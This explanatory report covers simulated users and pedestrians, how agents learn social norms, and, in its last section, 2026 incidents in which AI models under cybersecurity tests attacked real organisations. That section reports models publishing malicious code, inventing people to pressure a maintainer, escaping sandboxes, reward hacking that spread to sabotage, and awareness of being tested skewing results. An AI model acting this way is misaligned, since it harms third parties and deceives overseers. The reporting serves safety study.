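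The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is no detectable improvement. The one trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% against the untrained assistant and 57.3% against the one trained with the role-playing simulator. On a separate benchmark based on real requests, the untrained assistant met 51.1% of requirements. This rose to 53.6% after training with the plain role-playing simulator, 57.7% when that simulator also had real opening messages and personas, and 61.5% after training with the fine-tuned simulator. A larger model did help on this benchmark, where fine-tuning one with 32 billion parameters instead of 14 billion raised the share to 64.8%.

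These gains are modest, but they are credible because only the simulator differed and real people judged the result. The assistant had only 3 billion parameters, and the participants did only writing tasks. On the benchmark, the fine-tuned simulator had no significant advantage in mathematics or coding, where success depends less on understanding the user. The study didn't test customer service, so a developer of customer-service agents would need to repeat it with tools and shop rules.

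Messages alone don't show what users were thinking. In *MIMESIS*, a Meta project, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator on 21.2 million examples of human messages, then on 2,155 conversations whose users had explained why they wrote each message and what they thought of the replies. They identified 13 awkward habits from these explanations, such as judging an answer by an unstated standard or adding requirements late. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the simulator for showing these habits at plausible moments.

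The 9-billion-parameter version scored 94.0 on a test of how closely simulated conversations follow human ones, compared with 80.6 for Claude Opus 5. Agents trained with the new simulator averaged 29.5 when tested with nine others, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, and they led with all nine. But all nine test users were language models, so the result doesn't show that people would prefer these agents.

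Phan and colleagues also report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded with 63.6% of human users and with 82.4% to 84.4% of users simulated by leading commercial models. Zhou and colleagues obtained the same human figure with GPT-5.2. If both human figures come from the same conversations, part of the gap between human and simulated users arises because GPT-5.5 is a better agent than GPT-5.2, rather than because simulated users are easier to serve.

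*TRACER* (2026) trains a simulated customer to follow the course of a whole conversation. The simulator first learns from annotated human dialogues. It then talks to a fixed assistant and earns more reward when the conversation more closely follows what the real customer did from the same starting point. This should discourage it from writing realistic messages but giving in too soon. However, if the assistant behaves differently from the one in the recorded conversation, even a real customer would have reason to respond differently.

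Testing an agent with several simulators is an easy way to check whether it has merely adapted to one. In Suh and colleagues' study, the assistant trained with a plain role-playing simulator scored 88.5 with that simulator but 72.9 with the fine-tuned one. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain to check that the agents rank in the same order.

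### Scripted pedestrians

Robots that move among people train with simulated pedestrians, which are usually much simpler than simulated customers. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) distinguishes pedestrians that follow recorded paths from those that react according to a model. One common model, the social force model, treats a walker as if their destination pulled them forward while other people and walls pushed them away:

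$$\frac{d\mathbf{v}}{dt} = \frac{\mathbf{v}_{\text{goal}} - \mathbf{v}}{\tau} + \sum_j \mathbf{f}_j$$

Here $\mathbf{v}$ is the walker's velocity, $\mathbf{v}_{\text{goal}}$ is the velocity they would choose in an empty corridor, $\tau$ is how long they take to adjust, and each $\mathbf{f}_j$ is a push from another person or a wall. In another model, ORCA, each walker chooses from the velocities that avoid a collision in the next few seconds, taking the one closest to their preferred velocity. Each walker assumes that the other will do half the avoiding.

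Both models can produce plausible crowds, but neither includes what people think of one another's behaviour, so they can't teach a robot to go around two people who are talking.

A robot learns from simulated pedestrians how far it can rely on people to move. Suppose it meets a pedestrian in a narrow corridor. If it waits, it loses 2 points of reward for the delay. If it drives on, it loses nothing when the pedestrian steps aside and 50 points when they collide. If pedestrians step aside with probability $q$, driving on loses $50(1-q)$ points on average, so waiting is better whenever $q$ is below 0.96. In a simulation where people always give way, $q = 1$ and the robot learns never to wait. If only 90% of real pedestrians step aside, that robot will collide in one meeting in ten and lose 5 points per meeting on average.

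Such a robot also has no incentive to learn who can't easily move, such as somebody on crutches or reading a phone. Even if everyone does get out of its way, the reward doesn't measure whether they minded, so the robot could make people step aside all day and still have a perfect record of short routes and no collisions.

Simulated pedestrians that replay recorded paths can't react to a robot. *SocNavBench* (2021) tests robots in 33 scenarios built from recordings of real pedestrians. The recordings show where people wanted to go, so they suit a test of whether a robot can avoid disturbing them. But a robot trained among pedestrians who never give way may stand still in a busy corridor where real people would have let it through.

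Direct comparisons between scripted crowds and real people seem scarce. *Toward Human-Like Social Robot Navigation* (2023) warns that simplified pedestrian models may cause problems in real use, and provides recordings of people walking in everyday settings to help build better ones. *HEIGHT* (2024) comes closer to a comparison. Its researchers found real people more cautious around the robot than the ORCA pedestrian model predicts, so to suit a real robot they made the simulated pedestrians keep a greater distance. They also made pedestrians freeze when about to hit the robot from outside its field of view.

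On the real robot, the resulting policy circled widely around people when there were few of them. In dense crowds it stopped and turned until it found a gap, and outdoors it joined the stream of people going its way. This behavior is sensible, but the researchers had also matched the simulated camera and delays to the real ones, so the observations don't show how much the simulated pedestrians contributed. The freezing rule is also risky, because a robot that trains with it is never penalized for reversing into somebody it can't see. People may also become less cautious as they get used to robots.

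*Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025), a survey, still describes work on this gap as an emerging field. *NavIsaacLab* (2026) generates more realistic crowds and reports that its policies work on real robots without further training. In its demonstration, a robot completes a loop of a school corridor, which shows that it can navigate but not how much room people had to make for it.

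A developer could measure this by running one policy among scripted pedestrians and then among volunteers in the same corridor, recording who changed course at each meeting and by how much. If the volunteers stepped aside less often than the scripted pedestrians, the developer could lower $q$ to the measured rate and train again. If the volunteers did nearly all the stepping aside, the developer should ask whether they minded, because the collision count and travel time would not show it.

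## Teaching norms through interaction and testing the result

Once a developer knows which robot behaviors bother people in a corridor, the robot still has to learn to avoid them. The developer can write the norm into the reward or let the robot infer it from how people behave and respond to the robot.

### Writing a norm down or letting the agent infer it

To write a norm down, the developer subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward for each breach:

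$$r_t = r^{\text{task}}_t - \lambda\, v_t$$

Here $v_t$ is 1 if the agent breaks the norm at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. The developer must already know the norm and its exceptions, and must have a reward checker that recognizes a breach. An agent that maximizes its reward will also break the norm whenever it gains more than the penalty by doing so. With $\lambda = 20$, it will wait its turn if jumping the queue gains it 10 points, but will jump the queue if that gains it 30.

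An agent can infer an unwritten norm if people react visibly to breaches and the agent can tell which act caused each reaction. Suppose a café has three doors, and people object when somebody leaves by the left one. The norm might be that nobody may use the left door, or that everyone must use the right one. If another customer then leaves by the middle door and nobody objects, the second explanation is wrong. The agent can therefore also learn from behavior that draws no objection, including which doors customers avoid. If customers would otherwise choose evenly among the doors, the chance that ten in a row avoid the left one is $(2/3)^{10}$, or about 1.7%.

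### How NormGym hides a norm

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) tests whether AI agents can make such inferences. The tested agent is a newcomer in a grid world laid out as a café, bank, library or similar place, where five to nine other agents follow scripts. It has two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. It can break the community's hidden norm, but any agent that does so gets a red X that everyone can see for one step.

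A language model may already have learned ordinary norms from its training data, so the researchers wrote 50 arbitrary ones. Twelve restrict access, for example by banning one door. Eleven concern procedure, such as moving only on even-numbered turns. Sixteen set the shape of a queue, and eleven allocate shared resources such as seats, sometimes by shirt colour.

The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café and keeps a written statement of what it thinks the norm is. At least one other agent ignores the norm, so the newcomer can observe breaches. The researchers then freeze the statement and run three tests in the café and three in an unseen layout. In every test the shortest route breaks the norm. Joint success requires reaching both goals without a breach. The goals are included because an agent could avoid breaches by standing still.

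| Agent | Access | Procedure | Queueing | Allocation | All norms, café | All norms, unseen layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 30.3% | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4% | 45.5% | 20.8% | 48.5% | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1% | 0.0% | 37.5% | 15.2% | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 8.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.1% | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
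| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0% | 84.8% | 91.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% | 88.7% |

Two other small models, GLM-4.6V-Flash and Llama-3.2-11B, scored zero throughout. GPT-5.6 Sol scored more than twice as high when told the norm, so its main difficulty was finding the norm rather than following it. The order of the top two models is less certain. The three café tests for each norm depend on the same learned belief, so the 150 tests give less information than 150 independent ones would.

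People scored 88%, but that figure counts only the best performance on each norm. Fifty participants each tried two of the 25 norms, so about four people tried each one. If each person had a 40% chance of success, at least one of four would succeed 87% of the time. Li and colleagues wanted only to confirm that people could solve the tasks, and the figure isn't evidence that people are better at them than Opus 5.

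The researchers also tried including the norm in the reward. They trained a separate network on each norm for a million steps, giving 10 points for each goal and deducting 20 for a breach, 5 for a collision and 0.1 for each step. The better of two network designs reached 12.7% joint success in the café and 2.0% elsewhere. In the café, the penalties for breaches and collisions reduced the share of goals it reached from 98.3% to 16.0%, and it spent more than half its steps waiting.

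The scoring helps explain why the agents waited. An agent that reaches both goals but breaks the norm three times loses 40 points overall, while one that waits through a 200-step training episode loses only 20. A planner that knew the norm scored 100%, so the task allowed much better behaviour than the networks learned.

### Why watching others helped so little

Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol grade every agent's written belief after each step. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under test, but human raters agreed with about 70% of the grades in a sample. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly for about 50 steps and then mostly stopped improving, although the agents kept breaking norms. Beliefs improved most after an agent's own breaches, less after other agents' breaches, and hardly at all after compliant behaviour.

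In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents were not allowed to move within six squares of an agent from another group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents did this 173 times without getting a red X. The model revised this rule only when it got a red X itself.

The way the researchers presented the evidence may explain part of this pattern. According to the paper's appendix, the prompt included a written notice when the model had received a red X, but other agents' marks appeared only in the picture. The model's memory held the last ten steps and up to five earlier steps with a breach, so most of the compliant behaviour it had seen was soon lost. A fairer comparison would describe every agent's breaches in the same words and keep a running count of unpunished moves.

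Models also invented rules. In Opus 5's final beliefs, 43% of the rules had no basis in the norm and another 29% only restated the task. For one queue, it got the shape right but added a compulsory exit route and areas to avoid. Such inventions did little harm in NormGym, but they would make a real robot take pointless detours.

The successes were usually more than imitation. The researchers took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still scored 100% on six of the eight norms. On one of the other two, it inferred a rule about queueing from the pauses and missed the actual norm, which was a forbidden door.

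### Training on some norms and testing on others

To see whether training could help, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 norms and tested it on the other 17. They trained separately on each of the four families, so every test norm resembled some of the training norms.

| Training exercise | Joint success on unseen norms | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 23.5% |
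| Pick the norm from a list | 3.9% | 33.3% |
| Choose a permitted action | 2.0% | 43.1% |
| Judge whether another agent's move breaks the norm | 0.0% | 23.5% |
| Choose actions and judge moves | 13.7% | 44.1% |

The 13.7% success rate is seven successes in 51 tests, three for each of 17 norms. The model did learn the exercises. After the combined training, it judged other agents' moves correctly 83.6% of the time under unseen norms, up from a near-chance 53.4% before any training. But during live interaction its beliefs still barely changed when it watched others, so the extra successes may come mostly from choosing better moves. A larger model might gain more, but nobody has yet shown this.

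### Pedestrians and vehicles

NormGym's norms are arbitrary by design. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead looked for norms that people already use. In their computer game, a pedestrian and a vehicle approach the same crossing, and each player can only change speed. Players start with 50 points and lose some whenever they speed up or slow down. The first to cross gains 50 points. In a collision, the vehicle ends with −100 points and the pedestrian with −150.

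The researchers recorded 3,456 games between 96 people and compared those with high and low combined scores. They identified three principles of good coordination:

1. Outcome predictability means that it soon becomes clear who will go first. A network estimates the probability $p_i$ of each outcome (pedestrian first, vehicle first or collision), and the researchers compute the entropy $h = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$. This is about 1.58 when all three are equally likely and 0.57 when one has a 90% chance and the others 5% each.
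2. Value alignment means that one player claims priority while the other yields. The researchers give each player an angle from 0° (selfish) to 90° (altruistic), and in the best games the two angles add up to about 90°.
3. Advantage awareness means that the player who starts closer or faster tends to go first. The vehicle also tends to be more assertive, since it loses less in a collision.

Yang and colleagues wrote these principles into prompts for five fast language models, including versions of DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT. Each model took over from a human player for two seconds at thousands of points in the recorded games. When the prompt only described the task, four of the five models had a higher predicted collision risk than people. With the principles added, three of those four had a lower risk than people and were about as likely to cross first. The fourth was more likely than people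 to cross first, at no greater risk.

The models were too slow to play live, so the researchers trained small networks to copy DeepSeek's decisions under four prompts. Another 24 people then played 72 games each against these networks. When the prompt included the principles, the two players' combined score was nearly four times as high as with the plain prompt. It was also 51% higher than with a prompt to infer the other player's intention, 12% higher than with a prompt to put avoiding collisions first, and 43% higher than in games between two people.

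By these figures, the simple instruction to avoid collisions already raised the score to about three and a half times that of the plain prompt. The principles added a smaller but useful improvement, and human players scored highest when paired with the network that used them. The 43% advantage over human pairs is harder to interpret because the 96 original participants' pay depended on their rank, so anyone who helped an opponent risked earning less.

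The researchers also trained four networks to imitate the recorded human games, then had all the networks play one another. None of the four did as well as the network that used the principles. Of the four, the one trained only on the best games did worse than those trained on a wider range, probably because the best games had no examples of players recovering from a bad start. Yang and colleagues conclude that imitation can't recover the logic of human coordination, but four small networks trained on one dataset are too little evidence to show that about imitation in general.

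### A norm or only a payoff

In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues put their principles into the reward for reinforcement learning:

$$r = r^{\text{task}} + 0.010\,\frac{\Delta W}{100} - 0.010\,\max(0,\, E - 5.27) - 0.020\,\frac{|S - 90|}{90}$$

$W$ is the two players' expected combined score, $\Delta W$ is its change from one step to the next, $E$ is the entropy accumulated so far, and $S$ is the sum of the two angles. The resulting agent had a predicted collision risk of about 0.05, compared with 0.15 for an agent trained on the task reward alone. It also came first in a tournament of ten programs, but it never played against people.

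This was an imperfect test of the principles because the researchers also doubled the weight on collision risk within $r^{\text{task}}$, and the formula has no separate term for advantage awareness. $S$ settled near 90° and $E$ fell, but the agent was rewarded for both changes.

The agent has learned to reproduce a pattern that results from good coordination. But its reward doesn't include people's expectations of one another, which sustain a norm on Bicchieri's account. Even the "altruism" angle is calculated only from distances and speeds, so a pedestrian who slows down to read a phone counts as more altruistic. If the agent moved to a town where drivers always stop for pedestrians, its policy would stay the same until someone retrained it.

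Bicchieri allows that some people obey norms only to avoid punishment, so an agent that responds to a payoff may still be following a norm. It is more useful to ask whether the agent's conduct changes when the community's expectations change but the agent's reward function stays the same. This may not matter for a robot at one crossing with fixed customs, but a robot that works in several places needs to adapt.

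NormGym's language models could adapt, but their prompts described the point penalty for breaches. The program also generates the red X, and the scripted agents don't evaluate what the newcomer does. A high score shows that an agent can discover an enforced rule, but not whether it would follow the rule without enforcement.

### Unfamiliar partners in Melting Pot

DeepMind's Melting Pot tests whether agents can get along with players they have never met. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced it with about 85 test scenarios, and it now has more than 250. According to *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), the agents already know the game, so the test measures how they handle unfamiliar players. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) describes one game in which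 everyone earns little unless they all collect the same resource, so a newcomer has to find out which one the others have chosen.

A contest in 2023 drew 23 teams and used 51 held-out scenarios. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) estimated each entry's social abilities from the scenarios in which it did well. The top entries did especially well in scenarios that required none of these abilities, while some lower-scoring entries were better at following conventions and returning favours. The winner used a policy hard-coded for particular games. The estimates are rough because few scenarios required some of the abilities, but they are a good reason not to treat a high score as evidence of cooperation.

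A successor contest in 2024 used situations described in text, such as workers deciding whether to strike. In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report an average score of 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agents did worse in scenarios that required them to follow conventions or discourage antisocial behaviour. All of them ran on Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model, so the score is weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026. Several teams said their agents had done much better on the practice scenarios, which suggests overfitting.

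Researchers still use Melting Pot. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), an agent that predicts its partner's intention did best among the methods compared in a two-player mining game. This is evidence about teamwork more than norms, because the agent had a single partner rather than a group with its own conventions.

### Testing a robot that has to queue

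Suppose a delivery robot collects orders from a café counter. Before it works there alone, the developer could test it in five steps:

1. State the norm and its exceptions. The robot joins the end of the line and moves up when the person ahead does. It may go ahead if that person waves it forward, and it must clear the way in an emergency. Customers and staff should agree that this is the norm.
2. Vary the details that shouldn't matter, such as the position of the counter, the shape of the line and what people wear.
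3. Reverse the norm in a held-out community. Here the newest arrival goes to the front, and people object if someone goes to the back. The robot should be able to discover this only from what people do and how they react.
4. Make obeying costly. Give the robot a late order, a long line and a gap near the counter, then raise the cost of waiting in stages. If it starts pushing in at a certain cost, the norm has become a price.
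5. Try the robot with volunteers, at low speed, with an employee holding a stop button. Afterwards, ask the people in line whether it pushed in and whether they minded.

The simulated communities in the earlier steps can help the developer find out what the robot has learned. The table gives the behaviour to expect from three kinds of robot:

| Community | Memorized ordinary queueing | Copies the majority | Inferred the norm |
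|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queue in a new layout | Joins the back | Joins the back | Joins the back |
| Newest arrival goes to the front | Joins the back and draws objections | Goes to the front | Goes to the front |
| Everyone also pauses after each step, but nobody minds if someone doesn't | Ignores the pauses | Pauses | Ignores the pauses |
| Most people push in, and others object | Joins the back | Pushes in | Joins the back |

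Only a robot that has inferred the norm will behave correctly in all four communities. If a robot fails, the developer should tell it the norm and repeat the test, as Li and colleagues did with GPT-5.6 Sol. A robot that still fails has trouble carrying out the norm, which better inference won't fix.

The developer should count completed orders as well as breaches, because a robot can avoid jumping the queue by never approaching the counter. The developer should also measure the delay to other customers. In NormGym, weaker models made the other agents take longer routes. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* compares the tested agents' rewards with those of the other players, and argues for measures beyond the tested agents' own average. Even if the robot never jumps the queue, the developer needs enough trials to trust that result. After 60 independent trials without a breach,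 the true rate could still be as high as about 5%.

### Whose norms the agent learns

Yang and colleagues derived their principles from the games that earned the most points, and they don't report asking the players who ought to go first. In their data the vehicle tends to be more assertive because it has less to lose, yet many traffic laws require drivers to give way at marked crossings. Their players were adults using keyboards in a study at one Beijing university, and customs at real crossings in other countries may differ.

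A community can also have norms that an agent shouldn't follow. Some norms in NormGym require orange-shirted agents to use one door and green-shirted agents to use another, and an agent must obey them to get a perfect score. Among people, a rule like that could be segregation. Somebody has to decide which norms the robot should refuse to follow, because testing whether it can infer norms doesn't settle that. Members of a community may also disagree about a norm. Regulars at the café may think it fine to hold a place for a friend, while the people behind them resent it.

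Real disapproval is much harder to read than the red X that marks every breach in NormGym. There, a single unmarked exit by the left door proves that the agent was allowed to use it at that time. If real customers reacted to only one breach in five, the robot would have to see 14 people use the door without a reaction before the chance of seeing no reactions under a ban fell below 5%. NormGym's norms also stay fixed, and its scripted agents treat the newcomer like anyone else. Customers in a real café might decide that robots should wait until staff have served every person, and a robot trained among scripted agents would have no experience of norms changing in response to its arrival.

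## When an agent misjudges whether its surroundings are real

An agent that has practised only in virtual worlds, where its mistakes hurt nobody, may still assume they are harmless when it works in a real system. An agent that recognizes a test may also behave better there than in use, which would make the test result too favourable. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, uses the term "evaluation awareness" for an AI system's detection that it is being evaluated.

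The first danger stopped being hypothetical in 2026, when several models under test broke into the systems of real organizations.

### What the models had been told

On 30 July Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed three such incidents. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model gained access to an outside organization's systems. Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to break into a fictional organization's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment. The prompts also set no limits on where to look.

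Anthropic at first blamed a false belief. The models had taken real systems for part of the exercise, it said, and the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. Six weeks later it withdrew much of that. In Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), its researchers say they should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed from the models' own statements. They also added a fourth incident, from January. The four models had described their targets quite differently:

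| Model | What sent it beyond the exercise | What its reasoning called the target | What it did about signs of reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, early version | It had made its own target unreachable, and the command for giving up didn't work | Part of the exercise, but never a simulation | Hardly considered them |
| Opus 4.7 | It couldn't find the flag, and a real company had almost the same name as the fictional one | A real company that belonged to the exercise | Accepted them and carried on |
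| Mythos 5 | Its plan needed a public software registry | A simulation | Explained them away |
| Internal research model | Its target machine shut down after 24 hours | A replica of the whole internet | Misread them, then stopped when it recognized a real company |

### Why a false belief doesn't explain Mythos 5

Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. Early in the run, it reasoned that this would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the machines showed the year as 2026.

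Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could have recognized that the systems it was dealing with were real. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each response that the original had received, one at a time and without the rest of the run. The copies judged that 79% of the responses came from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly treated only about 1% as signs of the real internet. The model could evidently recognize the evidence, but interpreted it differently once it had committed to a plan.

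The researchers also strengthened the signs that the internet was real and replayed the run from just before the model committed to its plan. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted against the target about 45% of the time, as before. An explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet ended that line of attack, although in 22% of replays the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

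Even a sincere belief would have been a poor excuse. Let $p$ be the probability that the target is real, $H$ the harm if it is, and $G$ the value of finishing the exercise. Going ahead makes sense only if

$$G > pH$$

Researchers interrupted one replay to ask Mythos 5 for $p$, the probability that its surroundings were real, and it answered 5%. When they asked why it was proceeding, it lowered the figure to 1–2% or less. If harming a stranger is 1,000 times as bad as missing a flag, the expected harm at 1% is still ten times the gain from capturing the flag.

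Training in virtual worlds may push $p$ down. Suppose only one in 1,000 of an agent's past environments was real, and it now sees evidence that is 100 times as likely in a real system as in a simulated one. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the system is real are

$$\frac{P(\text{real} \mid E)}{P(\text{simulated} \mid E)} = 100 \times \frac{1}{999} \approx 0.1$$

or a probability of about 9%. (These numbers are invented.) An agent that reasoned perfectly from that history would still call the system simulated. Anthropic suggests something like this, since many of its training environments are simulations and its models may favour that conclusion whenever they are unsure.

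Training provides some direct evidence. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest conduct on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. In one, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card because, as it correctly judged, this was "a sandbox anyway". But the behaviour became rarer as training went on, and Anthropic found no single cause for the later incident, so the link between the two remains a hypothesis.

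The internal research model looked better in July because it had stopped by itself, but replays weakened that impression. When replayed from the point where it recognized that the company was real, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each further ten actions had the same independent chance of stopping it, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If a model that continues once tends to continue again, it might never have stopped.

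### Agents that had evidence the target was real

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. Asked during replays whether its target was a real operating company, it said yes 89% of the time. Asked whether it was authorized to be there, it said yes 75% of the time. Evidence about the target's reality therefore made little difference, while evidence about permission made a great deal:

| What researchers added to the replay | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted against the real company |
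|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 67% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23%, almost all of it only reading |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

A developer who responded to this incident only by teaching the model to recognize real systems would have fixed the wrong thing.

In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately left the internet connection open when it tested Mythos 5 in July. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's open-source project and invented people to press the maintainer into accepting it, but he refused.

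The replays of that run are the best evidence on timing. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that when, before the attack began, researchers edited the model's notes to warn of harm to real people, the share of replays in which it attacked fell from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model tended to continue, which Anthropic calls momentum. It gave up in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when researchers inserted explicit proof that the developers were real.

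In AISI's own experiments, however, telling Mythos 5 outright that the target was a real person with no part in the test did not make its attacks less frequent, according to Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5*. The model often acknowledged that it would do harm and then did it, as Kumari also reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Three other models attacked in 0% to 13% of Anthropic's replays, so an open connection and a frustrating task don't lead every model to attack.

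OpenAI's models went further in one respect by using a previously unknown flaw to get out of an isolated test environment. They then reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Most of the detailed evidence on the Claude incidents comes from the company that built the models. Anthropic has given METR access for an independent investigation. METR's report of 5 November on Anthropic's research is separate from it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

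### When an agent recognizes the test

In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI published a study of training meant to stop models from acting covertly against their instructions. In one experimental training run, the rate at which the model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6%. Models in the study acted covertly less often when their reasoning showed this awareness, and more often when the researchers removed it.

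A rise of that size can distort a safety test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the tests it doesn't recognize as tests and in none of the ones it does. If it recognizes 2% of tests, it will misbehave in 9.8% of them overall, but if it recognizes 20.6%, it will misbehave in only 7.9%. The model appears to misbehave about a fifth less often, even though its behavior in real use hasn't changed. The distortion could be larger, because a model may recognize a test without writing that it has.

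In the 2026 incidents, models behaved worse because they thought their surroundings were artificial. The two findings are compatible, because a model that suspects someone is checking its honesty has a reason to be honest, while one that thinks its victim is fictional has less reason to hold back. A model that writes "This is a test" could mean either, so developers should record which belief its reasoning expresses.

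This makes newer results hard to interpret. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after writing that the environment was simulated, which it was. They might hold back in a real system, or they might mistake a real system for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they know they are being evaluated.

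### How cheating in training spreads to other conduct

An agent can also keep bad habits from training without being confused about where it is. Faulty reward checkers let agents earn rewards by cheating, and Anthropic has studied what else such agents learn.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's own training where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about hiding its goals, and in 12% of trials tried to sabotage the code of a research project on detecting such cheating.

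Preventing the cheating also prevented the other misconduct. Ordinary safety training on conversations worked less well, because the model then behaved well in chat but still misbehaved in agentic tasks. A third remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It kept cheating, but the other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%, probably because cheating with permission doesn't teach a model that it is the sort of agent that breaks rules. Giving permission limits the damage from a bad checker, but the model still hasn't learned to do the task.

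The documents in that study gave the model a head start. In 2026 Anthropic trained a larger model on 80 real environments where cheating had occurred or was possible. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in simulated tests this model broke out of its sandbox (the sealed area where it was supposed to work), attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. Before this training, the model did not misbehave as much, which is good evidence that the environments caused the change. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, a version of Opus 4.8 trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of eight ordinary Claude models ever did.

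Both companies have named their training environments as a source of the 2026 problems, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic found faults in more than 10% of the environments it was using when it froze changes to them in April. The faults included broken tasks and chances to cheat.

### What environment builders can do

The first step is to isolate the test system. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to allow no connection except to the model, to check this before every evaluation, and to have the model try to escape under supervision first. AISI has also stopped leaving internet access open. Isolation would have prevented all four misconfiguration incidents, but it depends on software that may have undiscovered flaws, as OpenAI's case showed.

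A live monitor can stop what isolation misses if the agent's reasoning doesn't mislead it. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the reasoning described everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. In another run, however, the monitor would probably have missed the harm the internal research model had done if the model hadn't written about it. Builders should therefore run the monitor both with and without the reasoning.

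The prompt should state boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," which stays valid even if somebody has misconfigured a machine. "You do not have internet access" may turn out to be false, and an agent that believes the statement has grounds to dismiss whatever it finds online. The prompt should also name the systems that are in scope. However, instructions become less effective as the agent takes more turns. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 of its scope immediately before its next action, it stopped 90% of the time, but with three of its own turns in between, it stopped only 40% of the time. A run of a thousand actions therefore needs something outside the agent to enforce the boundary.

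Every task should also give the agent an honest way to end it. Two of the four models went wrong after their targets became unreachable, and the early Opus 4.6 tried eight times to give up. When researchers replayed the internal research model's run with a working command for ending an impossible task, the model used the command every time, within four turns of finding its target gone. But an agent with such a command may also quit tasks that are merely hard. In 18.6% of the training episodes where Anthropic's classifier caught Mythos 5 arguing its way around a constraint, the model invented an excuse to give up. The checker must therefore be able to distinguish impossible tasks from hard ones.

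Builders can use that knowledge in training. Anthropic takes an existing task, blocks the legitimate solution, and rewards the agent only if it accepts failure without trying to get round the block. It left early versions of these environments out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now calls this a mistake. In a later experiment, it continued training from the same midpoint with more of these environments. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. The scenarios were simulated, and a model did the grading. In separate work, Anthropic found that teaching a model both examples of good conduct and the principles behind it worked better than teaching either alone.

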